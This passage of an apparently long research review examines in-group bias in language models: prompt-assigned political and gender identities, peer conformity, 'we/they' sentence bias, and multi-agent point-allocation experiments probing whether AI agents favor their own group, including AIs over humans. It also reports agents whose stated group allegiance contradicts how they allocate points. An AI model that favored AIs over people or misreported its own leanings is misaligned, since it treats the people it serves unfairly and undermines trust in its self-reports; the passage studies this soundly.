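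With ten other participants, models picked the group's word 49 percentage points more often if they had sometimes produced it themselves, 30 points more often if they had never produced it but its meaning was similar, and no more often if its meaning was very different. For words the models had sometimes produced, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

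Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used no group labels, and several of their words could reasonably complete the sentence, so agreeing with the group was often not an error. Their results still matter for repeating the AI-human test on current models, which may ignore a plainly wrong majority whether it consists of AIs or humans. The models would then show no conformity for the labels to change. A more sensitive test would use questions on which the model wavers between two answers and tell it in half the runs that it is human.

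## Political, cultural and gender identities assigned by prompt

The studies of humans and AIs described so far assigned the model to only one side or left its side unclear. Human groups are easier to work with, and several researchers have tested what happens when they tell the same model that it is a Democrat and then a Republican, or a man and then a woman.

### Democrats and Republicans

In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong and colleagues asked four models how strongly they agreed with twelve statements from political compass tests, questionnaires that place people on a map of political views. Six statements expressed Republican values, such as the view that abortion should be illegal unless the woman's life is in danger, and six expressed Democratic values, such as the view that owning marijuana for personal use should not be a crime. The models chose from six answers, which the researchers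 scored from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Each model answered every statement 100 times, in a new session each time.

The Republican prompt began "You are a Republican" and added that the model believed in fewer government services and the free market. The Democratic prompt had the same form but called for more services. The researchers measured how much each identity changed the model's agreement with political statements, compared with a baseline without an identity. They defined in-group bias as the change for the assigned party's statements and out-group bias as the change for the other party's. The results for GPT-4o follow.

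| Assigned identity | Democratic statements | Republican statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.43 | −1.53 | +3.96 |
| Democrat | +2.84 | −2.54 | +5.38 |
| Republican | −0.54 | +0.90 | −1.44 |

Without an identity, the model leaned strongly toward Democratic views. The Republican identity raised its agreement with Republican statements by 2.43 points and lowered its agreement with Democratic ones by 2.97. Dong and colleagues present this as a way to reduce bias, because the gap between the two averages fell from 3.96 to 1.44 points. But the lean also reversed, leaving the model moderately in favor of Republican views.

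The leans of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, calculated the same way from the published averages, also reversed, to about −0.8 and −1.1. Gemini Pro's shrank from 4.0 to 0.4 without reversing. The figures for Llama and Gemini are rougher because those models did not answer some statements. *I Am Not Them* (2024), an earlier study by the same group (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues), used a somewhat different set of statements. In that study, GPT-3.5 was almost neutral when given the Republican identity, with a difference of 0.17. Whether the assigned identity reduces or reverses the default lean therefore depends on the model and the questions, but the answers moved toward the assigned party in every case.

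In the worked example's terms, GPT-4o's lean toward Democratic views is about 2.0 points and its swing is about 3.4. The identity could reverse the model's position because the swing was larger than the lean. The score without an identity, 3.96, is well above the lean because the scale stops at +3. The model's agreement with Democratic statements was already near that limit, so the Democratic identity could add very little.

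The limits of the scale also weaken a claim that Dong and colleagues emphasize, that opposition to the out-group is at least as strong as support for the in-group. The conference version, *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2026), repeats the claim that the two are equally strong. Under the Republican identity, GPT-4o's agreement with Republican statements rose by 54 percent of the 4.53 points possible, and its agreement with Democratic statements fell by 55 percent of the 5.43 points possible. Under the Democratic identity, agreement with Democratic statements rose by 72 percent of the possible amount, and agreement with Republican statements fell by 69 percent. Relative to the room available, support and opposition changed about equally, and the larger out-group numbers mostly reflect where the model started.

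The 2024 *I Am Not Them* reports a much larger imbalance in its main experiment, on culture. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 an individualist persona in English, French and German and a collectivist one in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, then asked it to rate its agreement with 17 statements from 1 to 9. Agreement with the other culture's values changed by an average of 3.96 points, compared with 1.15 for the persona's own. But in English, the model without a persona rated individualist statements 7.00 and collectivist ones 7.37, so agreement with the persona's own values could rise by only two points, while agreement with the other culture's could fall by more than six. The researchers also tested only one persona in each language, so the experiment can't show whether the opposite persona would have reversed the result.

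### Holding a group's opinions and favoring its members

The survey shows that a model takes on the opinions of its assigned party. Agreeing with Republican statements is part of being a Republican, so it doesn't show that the model would favor Republicans, for example by giving a Republican more points than a Democrat.

The prompts gave the model both an identity label and a description of some of its opinions, so the researchers tested each separately. "You are a Republican" by itself moved GPT-4o by +2.59 points on Republican statements and −3.24 on Democratic ones, slightly more than the full prompt did. The description of small government without the label moved it by only +0.47 and −0.87. From the label alone, the model inferred views on abortion, marijuana and adoption that the prompt never mentioned. A model can make these inferences from knowledge of Republicans without any attachment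 to them.

Dong and colleagues' gender test is closer to a test of favoritism, because its ten statements are hostile claims about men or women as groups, such as "Women are too easily offended." The prompts were "Suppose you are a man" and "Suppose you are a woman." Negative scores mean GPT-4o rejected the claims.

| Assigned identity | Claims about men | Claims about women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
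| None | −1.06 | −2.58 | 1.52 |
| Woman | −0.54 | −2.43 | 1.89 |
| Man | −1.80 | −2.08 | 0.28 |

The model defended women more firmly than men under all three conditions, though the male identity nearly closed the gap. The lean toward women (about 1.1 points) was larger than the swing (about 0.8), whereas in politics the swing was larger. The female identity also made the model slightly less firm in rejecting hostile claims about women, the opposite of in-group favoritism. When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5, neither identity made that model more hostile to the other sex.

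An instruction not to discriminate by gender reduced the gender gap to 0.43, almost as much as the male identity did. The equivalent instruction about politics reduced the political gap only from 3.96 to 3.00. The Republican identity reduced the size of the gender gap to 0.93, although it doesn't specify a sex. Dong and colleagues compare this to partisan sorting, in which people's other identities line up with their party. The model seems to have given the answers it predicted a typical Republican would give.

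The researchers also ran both surveys with the prompt "You are a human." GPT-4o still leaned toward Democratic views and still defended women more firmly, so assigning an identity shifts the answers only if the identity is relevant to the question. None of the statements concerned AI systems, so this control doesn't test whether a model told it is human favors humans.

### A similar peer against a correct one

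Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, measured which peers a model trusts. They gave an agent a one-sentence persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values evidence, and had it answer a multiple-choice question alone. The agent then saw two peers' answers, without arguments, and answered again. One peer had a persona similar to the agent's and the other had a dissimilar one. A language model had written the peers' personas at six levels of similarity, from "completely unrelated" to "almost same".

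When the two peers gave different wrong answers, agents that had been right at first adopted the more similar peer's answer more often than the other's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects, GPT-4o's preference for the more similar peer grew from 4.3 percentage points when the peers differed little in their similarity to the agent to 20.8 when they differed most. Hiding the personas removed most of the preference.

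The researchers then had one of the peers give the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on MMLU-Pro when the peers differed most in similarity.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 58.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 49.8 | 86.1 |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 34 points when the similar peer gave the correct answer, but by only 5 when the dissimilar peer did. GPT-4o still answered wrongly 42 percent of the time when the dissimilar peer was right, so similarity can have led it to the wrong answer in at most 42 percent of those cases. When the two peers differed least in similarity, accuracy was about the same whether the dissimilar peer was right (71.9 percent) or the similar one was (72.9 percent).

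The effect was also much weaker when only one peer spoke. GPT-4o adopted that peer's wrong answer 38.3 percent of the time when the peer was similar and 30.8 percent when the peer was dissimilar. Similarity therefore seems to matter most when the agent has to choose between two peers. It also mattered more in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate, which is consistent with the agent using similarity as a clue when it didn't know the answer.

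The clue may sometimes be sensible. In Lei and colleagues' example, the engineer's similar peer is a data scientist who emphasizes analytical thinking, while the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Anyone might trust the data scientist more on a technical question. Such differences would partly cancel out if the agents varied enough that an artist was sometimes the similar peer, but the paper does not report results by type of persona. The safest comparison would be to give an engineer and an artist the same two peers and check whether the preference reverses.

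Shared identity has a similar effect in larger groups. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) found that agents conform more to others with the same persona. This held across several models, group sizes and numbers of rounds.

### "We are" and "They are" after further training

The sentence-completion studies help explain where these patterns come from. The published version of Hu and colleagues' study covers 77 models, including chat models that can't simply continue a sentence. The researchers gave those models surrounding web text and asked them to complete a sentence in it. The chat models praised "us" and disparaged "them" less than the untuned models did, and for several of them, the difference was not significant.

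Comparing models from the same family shows the effect of training more clearly. Training models to follow instructions (instruction tuning) significantly reduced their negativity about "them" but not their positivity about "us". Models tuned on preferences, usually people's ratings of answers, tended to show less of both. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found that instruction tuning often narrowed the sentiment gap between "we" and "they" in Chinese, but that differences in toxic language were more persistent.

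An assigned identity can bring the pattern back. Prama and colleagues had five later models complete the same sentences as a conservative, as a liberal or with no persona, and had GPT-4.1 score the results from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1's sentences about "them" averaged 45 for hostility with no persona, 69 with a liberal persona and 87 with a conservative one. Across the models, conservative personas were more hostile to the out-group and liberal ones were generally warmer toward the in-group. These scores are approximate because GPT-4.1 judged its own writing as well as other models', and its ratings differed from people's by 12.6 points on average.

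### Why the assigned side matters more here

Political answers followed the assigned party even when that reversed the model's default. The human-AI results are more one-sided. In Wang and colleagues' allocation task, describing the other group as human nearly eliminated favoritism. In Soffer and colleagues' conformity test, the gap between AI and human majorities was less than half the gap between team colors. Part of the contrast may come from the study designs, because neither study gave the model both human and AI identities. But an AI identity might also have less effect than a political one, for two plausible reasons.

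Training text is full of partisans describing their own side, so a model told that it is a Republican has many examples to draw on. Sincere writing by AIs about "us AIs" must be rare in comparison, and people seldom introduce themselves as human.

The best evidence that such text matters comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained several older models further on posts by US partisans. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are". Afterward, they were 361 percent higher. The odds of a negative sentence were 83 percent higher after "They are" before the training and 550 percent higher afterward. When the researchers repeated the training on a small model, GPT-2, with every positive "we" sentence and every negative "they" sentence removed, both biases stayed near or below their original levels. Removing only half of these sentences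 made little difference.

Prama and colleagues offer weaker evidence of the same kind. When given a political persona, OLMoE scored 45 to 76 percent below the average of the other models, which they attribute to its training data, which contained no social media. But OLMoE is also small and differs from the other models in many other ways, and its data did include general web pages, where political argument is common.

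Partisan text can't be the whole explanation, because models also followed labels that have no partisans. Soffer and colleagues' models sided with whichever team they were assigned, Group Blue or Group Green, and Del Giudice and colleagues' agents formed factions around shuffled model names. A general habit of favoring "us" could produce these results without any text about the particular group. That habit should also apply to a model told it is an AI, unless something else limits it.

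The other possible explanation for that limit is training on how to treat people. Bias fell after instruction and preference tuning, which fits this explanation. So does the gender test, where GPT-4o kept rejecting hostile claims about women even when told it was a man. Dong and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias may have produced its default preference for women. If so, training can create a preference that an assigned identity weakens but does not reverse, and trained deference to humans would show the same pattern. The political test is a reason for caution, because one word in the prompt reversed the model's Democratic lean, which developers' training may also have helped create.

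The difference between the tasks could matter as much as either kind of training. Someone who asks a "Republican" for an opinion on abortion wants a Republican's opinion, so the model is following the prompt when it gives one. Giving that opinion treats nobody worse, whereas dividing points between a person and an AI involves treating one of them worse. A fairer comparison would have the "Republican" divide points between a Democrat and a Republican.

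Researchers could also adapt Hu and colleagues' method by training copies of one model on text in which AI systems describe themselves as "we", then testing each copy under a human identity and an AI identity in turn. If an AI identity has a weak effect because such text is scarce, this training should increase the difference between results under the two identities. If the effect is weak because models are trained on how to treat people, the copies should still treat humans well under both identities.

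## Group labels when giving points has a cost

Chen tested whether agents still favor their group when they could keep the points instead of giving them away. The groups were arbitrary teams of agents and none were labeled human, so the results are only indirect evidence about favoritism between humans and AIs. But the experiments separate the effect of a group label alone from what an agent learns by watching its group, which no human-AI study has done.

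### The label effect and the history effect

Chen split eight agents into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold, and reshuffled the names for every run. The agents knew one another only by codes such as A7. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other. Each agent had a log of the divisions that involved it, with the group names attached. By the end, the log held about thirty events.

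Each agent then made a series of single decisions, with no memory of its answers to the earlier ones. These came in matched pairs that differed in exactly one respect, such as whether the prompt included the log or showed the recipients' groups. Favoritism on Chen's scale is the in-group member's points minus the out-group member's, and two differences matter most:

label effect = favoritism with labels shown − favoritism with labels hidden (no log in either case)

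history effect = favoritism with labels and the log − favoritism with labels alone

Suppose an agent without a log splits ten points 5 to 5 when the labels are hidden and 7 to 3 when they are visible. Favoritism, the difference between the two shares, rises from 0 to 4, so the label effect is 4. If the agent splits the points 9 to 1 once it has the log, favoritism rises to 8, so the history effect is also 4.

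Chen ran these decisions in two versions. In the first, the agent had to give away all ten points, and the prompt included the line "you receive nothing either way". In the second, the agent could keep any points it didn't give away.

### Free points and costly points

Among the 12 OpenAI models with a clear label effect when giving was free, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when the agent could keep points. Across all 15 OpenAI models, the median fell from 4.9 to 1.9. The history effect grew instead: it was usually about one point when giving was free, but between 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 models when the agent could keep points.

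| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | −0.24 | 0.73 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
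| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.6 Terra's results show why history seems to have so little effect when giving is free. With the label alone, the model already gave nearly all ten points to the in-group member, so adding the log could barely increase that number.

The history effect also extended to strangers. Chen added two newcomers, whom the log mentioned only in a line stating their groups and that neither had interacted with anyone yet. On gpt-4.1-mini, the log still increased favoritism toward the newcomer from the agent's own group by 3.49 points, almost as much as for peers the agent had played with.

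Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 split the points evenly in the free task whether or not they could see the labels. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies in the runs where agents built up their history by playing. The three GPT-5.6 models are also recent but had label effects between 4.7 and 9.6, so being recent isn't enough to make a model split evenly.

The fall from 6 points to 2 exaggerates how much the agents' preference between the two recipients changed. Agents without a log kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points in the costly version, so they had fewer to divide. If an agent always gives the in-group member three quarters of what it gives away, it splits ten points 7.5 to 2.5 when it has to give them all away, and its favoritism is 5. If it keeps six and gives away four, it splits them 3 to 1, and its favoritism is only 2, although it favors its group in the same proportion.

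Something like this may have happened in one of Chen's tests. When the agent could keep points, it kept about four, and the label effect fell to about 2.6. With a gap of that size, the other six points would split into roughly 4.3 and 1.7, so the in-group member would still get about 70 percent of what the agent gave away, although Chen describes the split as almost even.

The same arithmetic inflates the history effect. With a log, agents on most models kept no more than 2.8 points, so they had more to divide between the recipients, and the gap could grow even if each recipient's share stayed the same. Chen uses the in-group member's share of the points given to identify models that had reached the ceiling, but reports the main results in points. The share would be a better measure for comparing the free and costly versions.

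### What a cost means to a model

Points in a prompt have no real value, so the test is hypothetical even when the model has to give up its own points. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, assume that language models don't want anything and treat their choices as learned tendencies. They had open-weight models play games in which the model could keep some or all of a sum. Most models offered close to an even split, even where a purely selfish player would have shared nothing. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models likewise gave away more than people did in a dictator game.

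The models became less generous when Cook and colleagues described the decision as a currency exchange instead of an allocation. Personas had a weaker and less reliable effect, which suggests that telling a model who it is may matter less than how the task is described.

Chen's option to keep points could reduce the label effect in two ways. The model may weigh its own loss against helping its group, or it may treat the task as a question about how generous to be rather than which group to favor. One of Chen's checks fits the second explanation slightly better. On gpt-4.1-mini, the effects per ten points were the same whether the agent had 4 coins to divide or 100, so a larger nominal loss made no difference. A stronger test would vary how many points the model gives up for each point it gives. If the model weighs its loss, the label effect should shrink gradually as that number rises. If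 the option changes what the task seems to be about, most of the drop should occur as soon as the option is available.

### Small changes in wording

Chen also changed the free prompt one phrase at a time, using 72 calls for each version. With the original prompt, agents gave all ten points to one recipient in 54 to 58 percent of cases. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" reduced that share to 25 percent. The deletion did not change the agent's options, since it could not keep anything under either version.

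This is some of the best evidence for the instruction account. The deleted sentence doesn't mention groups, but it states that the result doesn't matter to the model, which leaves the labels as the only obvious basis for a decision. A model that infers the purpose of the exercise from the prompt would then make more extreme choices.

Chen repeated both tasks with four wordings: the original, one in plain prose, a compressed list of keys and values, and one that replaced "group" with "team". The label effect in the free task varied by 3 to 5 points across the wordings. The "team" wording raised GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra to the ten-point maximum, though both were already above 9 with the original wording.

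In the costly task, the label effect stayed small under every wording, with a median range of 1.2 points across wordings. The history effect was less stable, varying by more than 2 points on 8 of the 15 OpenAI models. On gpt-4.1-mini, the plain prose wording eliminated it, taking it from 3.77 to −0.10. Chen therefore makes the strong claim about history only for the nine stronger models, on which the effect exceeded 2 points under every wording.

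Adding a cost to giving points reduces the wording effect that matters most for assigned identity, though wording can still affect the results. If a model told that it is an AI gives another AI two extra points when giving has no cost, that difference is smaller than the change Chen produced by rephrasing the prompt.

### Giving an agent a new group

In one of the single decisions Chen lists, the agent keeps its full log but receives a reissued team label. This would be the most direct test here of assigned identity against history, since the log would place the agent in one group and the prompt would place it in another. The paper gives no figures for this decision.

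The nearest result comes from an experiment on changing groups. Chen set up three groups of four agents with unequal wealth and had them play the ten rounds. Each agent then received several scripted continuations of its log, including ones in which it joined another group. Afterward, it divided points between two agents it had never played with, one from its old group and one from its new group.

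Agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favored the stranger from the new group. GPT-5.6 Terra did so by 9.8 points out of 10. Even after ten rounds of experience with the old group, a new label reversed which group's strangers the agents favored.

The identity account predicts this pattern, but the log may still have contributed. The agents had seen in it that members of a group favor one another. An agent could have kept following that rule after it moved, with its new label determining whom it favored. The scripts also described the move as an event in the agent's life, rather than just stating its group, as in "you are in Group Gold".

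The models differed more when the agent knew the people involved. GPT-5.6 Luna still favored familiar members of its old group by 3.6 points, while Terra favored its new group by 6. But Terra still said that it belonged with its old group, as did GPT-5.2 and o4-mini. On these three models, 79 to 89 percent of agents said they preferred the group they had left while giving more points to their new one.

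That mismatch matters for any test that assigns a model a human identity. Researchers can ask the model what it is, but its answer may not predict which group it favors when it divides points. For example, a model that identifies itself as an AI might still divide points as the assigned human would.

### Scripted histories

Chen wrote the agents' logs by hand to find out what in them the agents were responding to. In a *polarized* history, each group favored itself. In an *equal* history, everyone split the points five and five. In a *reversed* history, the agent's own group favored the other group. In a fourth history, the recipients' individual records conflicted with their groups' records. Each group favored itself overall, but the in-group recipient had always been stingy toward the agent and the out-group recipient had always been generous.

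The table shows favoritism in the costly task, with the group labels hidden at the moment of decision.

| Model | Polarized | Equal | Reversed | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

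For all 15 OpenAI models, favoritism was between 0 and 1.6 points after the equal history and negative after the reversed one. Chen concludes that agents copy the behavior they have observed rather than having a fixed tendency to favor their group.

Astra was capable of taking sides, since it strongly favored its own group after a polarized history. In the live runs, though, it opened with an even split, saw the other copies of itself do the same, and continued splitting evenly. Opus 5.5 copied its group's generosity toward outsiders to some extent but hardly copied favoritism toward its own side, which Chen attributes to a built-in reluctance.

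The results for the reversed history are strong evidence that an assigned group is not enough to determine whom a model favors. They are less decisive about copying, because the agent may have been repaying individuals. The labels were hidden, so the agent had to recognize recipients by their codes. When Chen replaced the codes with new ones, favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The log showed how recipients with familiar codes had treated the agent, so an agent that simply rewards generosity would favor insiders after a polarized history.

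The fourth script separates the two explanations. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favored the generous outsider, as the repayment explanation predicts, while the four smallest favored the stingy insider. Terra favored the generous outsider almost as much as it had favored the insider after the ordinary polarized history.

Repayment can't be the whole explanation, though. When Chen showed agents only their own past allocations, not what they had received, most models still favored their group by 4.5 points or more. The newcomers had also never given the agent anything. An agent might predict that a newcomer would be generous because others in the same group had been, but that can't explain why its own past choices had such a large effect.

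Copying also doesn't explain how the favoritism started. In the first round the agents had no behavior to observe, so any favoritism must have come from the label, the wording or their training. Once they had acted on it, the log contained a pattern to copy. The label effect of roughly two points in the costly task also appeared without a log. Chen's results therefore support copying as the reason favoritism grows and spreads, but a weak initial response to the label may start it.

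Another set of scripts shows that the group's behavior can easily undo that response. For five rounds, two named members of the agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. Although the agent's label stayed the same, agents on 12 of the 15 OpenAI models gave much less to members who had not taken part in the targeting. Most agents kept 8 or 9 of the 10 points for themselves instead of favoring the other group.

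Chen then compared ways to repair the damage. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, Terra's favoritism toward its group was 2.3 points if nobody had done anything, 6.1 if the offenders had apologized, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. Chen interprets the reprimand as a signal of what the group considers acceptable. The copying account also predicts that agents will treat other members better after one member shares a prize with the group, but agents on nearly all models did not. Chen suggests that a single act changes one person's reputation, while agents infer a norm from repeated behavior.

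### Visible labels over 500 turns

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) gives the label a larger role. Lee simulated 20 agents, split evenly between two invented groups, Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and picked one of six actions: compliment, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip, criticize or offer an alliance.

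Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, starting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fixed rules, not the models, determined these scores. For example, when one agent complimented another, each agent's trust in the other rose by 0.15. Trust bias is an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group.

Lee ran 20 simulations per condition on each of six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The average trust biases were as follows.

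| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, cooperation rationed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

Visible labels increased the bias in all six models, and the bias was still growing after 500 turns. The agents mostly complimented insiders more often and gave outsiders neutral responses, without becoming more hostile, so a count of each type of action would have revealed little. Mentioning the groups just twice per turn, once for the agent and once for its partner, produced 34 to 80 percent of the full effect.

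The hidden-label condition is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompt included the agent's own group tag but never its partner's, so the agent couldn't tell who was in its group. A bias near zero confirms that the simulation's rules don't create favoritism by themselves. It doesn't show how agents behave when nobody mentions the groups but they can still tell who belongs to each, as Chen's agents could from their logs.

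Over the 500 turns, each agent acted only about 25 times and had 19 possible partners, so it approached each one once or twice on average. With so little shared history, most of the favoritism probably came from the model's response to the label at each meeting, which the trust rules then accumulated. In one pair of consecutive turns that Lee prints, an agent trusted two partners equally but complimented the one from its own group and was neutral toward the other.

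These results are compatible with Chen's. Lee's agents gave up nothing when they complimented someone, so the simulation resembles Chen's free task, where labels alone have large effects. The rationed condition comes closer to requiring a sacrifice, since each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance in only two of every ten of its turns. Lee predicted that scarcity would not reduce favoritism, partly because competition for resources intensifies hostility between groups of people, but the average bias was lower on all six models. Rationing also reduced the number of actions that could raise trust, which may account for some of the drop. An agent that used its allowance on an insider still gave up nothing of its own, so the condition did not test whether agents favor insiders even at a personal loss.

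### From arbitrary teams to humans and AIs

The cost objection applies most directly to the allocation experiment by Wang and colleagues, who told each allocator that it would receive no points in the trial. They used gpt-4o-mini, and on that model Chen's label effect was only a little over half as large in the costly task as in the free one. Wang and colleagues might therefore have found less favoritism between their two groups of agents if the allocators could have kept points.

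This objection is weaker against the finding that the agents showed almost no bias against a supposedly human group. Favoritism tends to look larger when giving points takes nothing from the giver, so the design is unlikely to have hidden a strong preference for agents over humans. The agents might still have shared less with humans than with one another if they could have kept the points.

Chen's scripted histories also support the idea that Wang and colleagues' agents drifted toward the in-group because they repeated decisions stored in memory. When Chen showed gpt-4o-mini only its own record of favoring its group, it favored the group by 4.5 points, compared with a label effect of 1.5 points.

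Other human-AI experiments already involved some nominal loss. In Johnson and Obradovich's dictator game, the model kept whatever it didn't share. In Soffer and colleagues' conformity test, siding with a wrong majority meant giving up a correct answer. The results of these experiments have other problems, but the cost objection doesn't apply to them in the same way.

Neither Chen nor Lee told any agent that it was human or that it was dealing with a human, so applying their results to favoritism between humans and AIs is an inference. Lee expects labels with real-world meaning to produce stronger favoritism than invented ones. That may be true of nationalities or political parties, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment the description "human" nearly eliminated favoritism. Training on how to treat people could limit the favoritism an agent copies, much as Opus 5.5 hardly copied favoritism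 toward its own team.

Adding a cost to a human-AI test also makes the results ambiguous. If a model told that it is an AI keeps points for itself, the researcher can't tell whether it is being selfish or favoring AIs over the human, because the points stay with an AI. Charging the model the same fee for any unequal split, whichever recipient it favored, would avoid this.

Testing models that split everything evenly would require a further change to the experiment. A researcher could give such a model a scripted log in which humans favor humans and AIs favor AIs to the same degree, then tell the model it is human in half the runs and an AI in the other half. If the model is only following the norm in the log, it should favor its assigned group equally strongly in both cases. If it favors humans more when told it is human than it favors AIs when told it is an AI, that would suggest a bias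 toward humans that the log can't explain.
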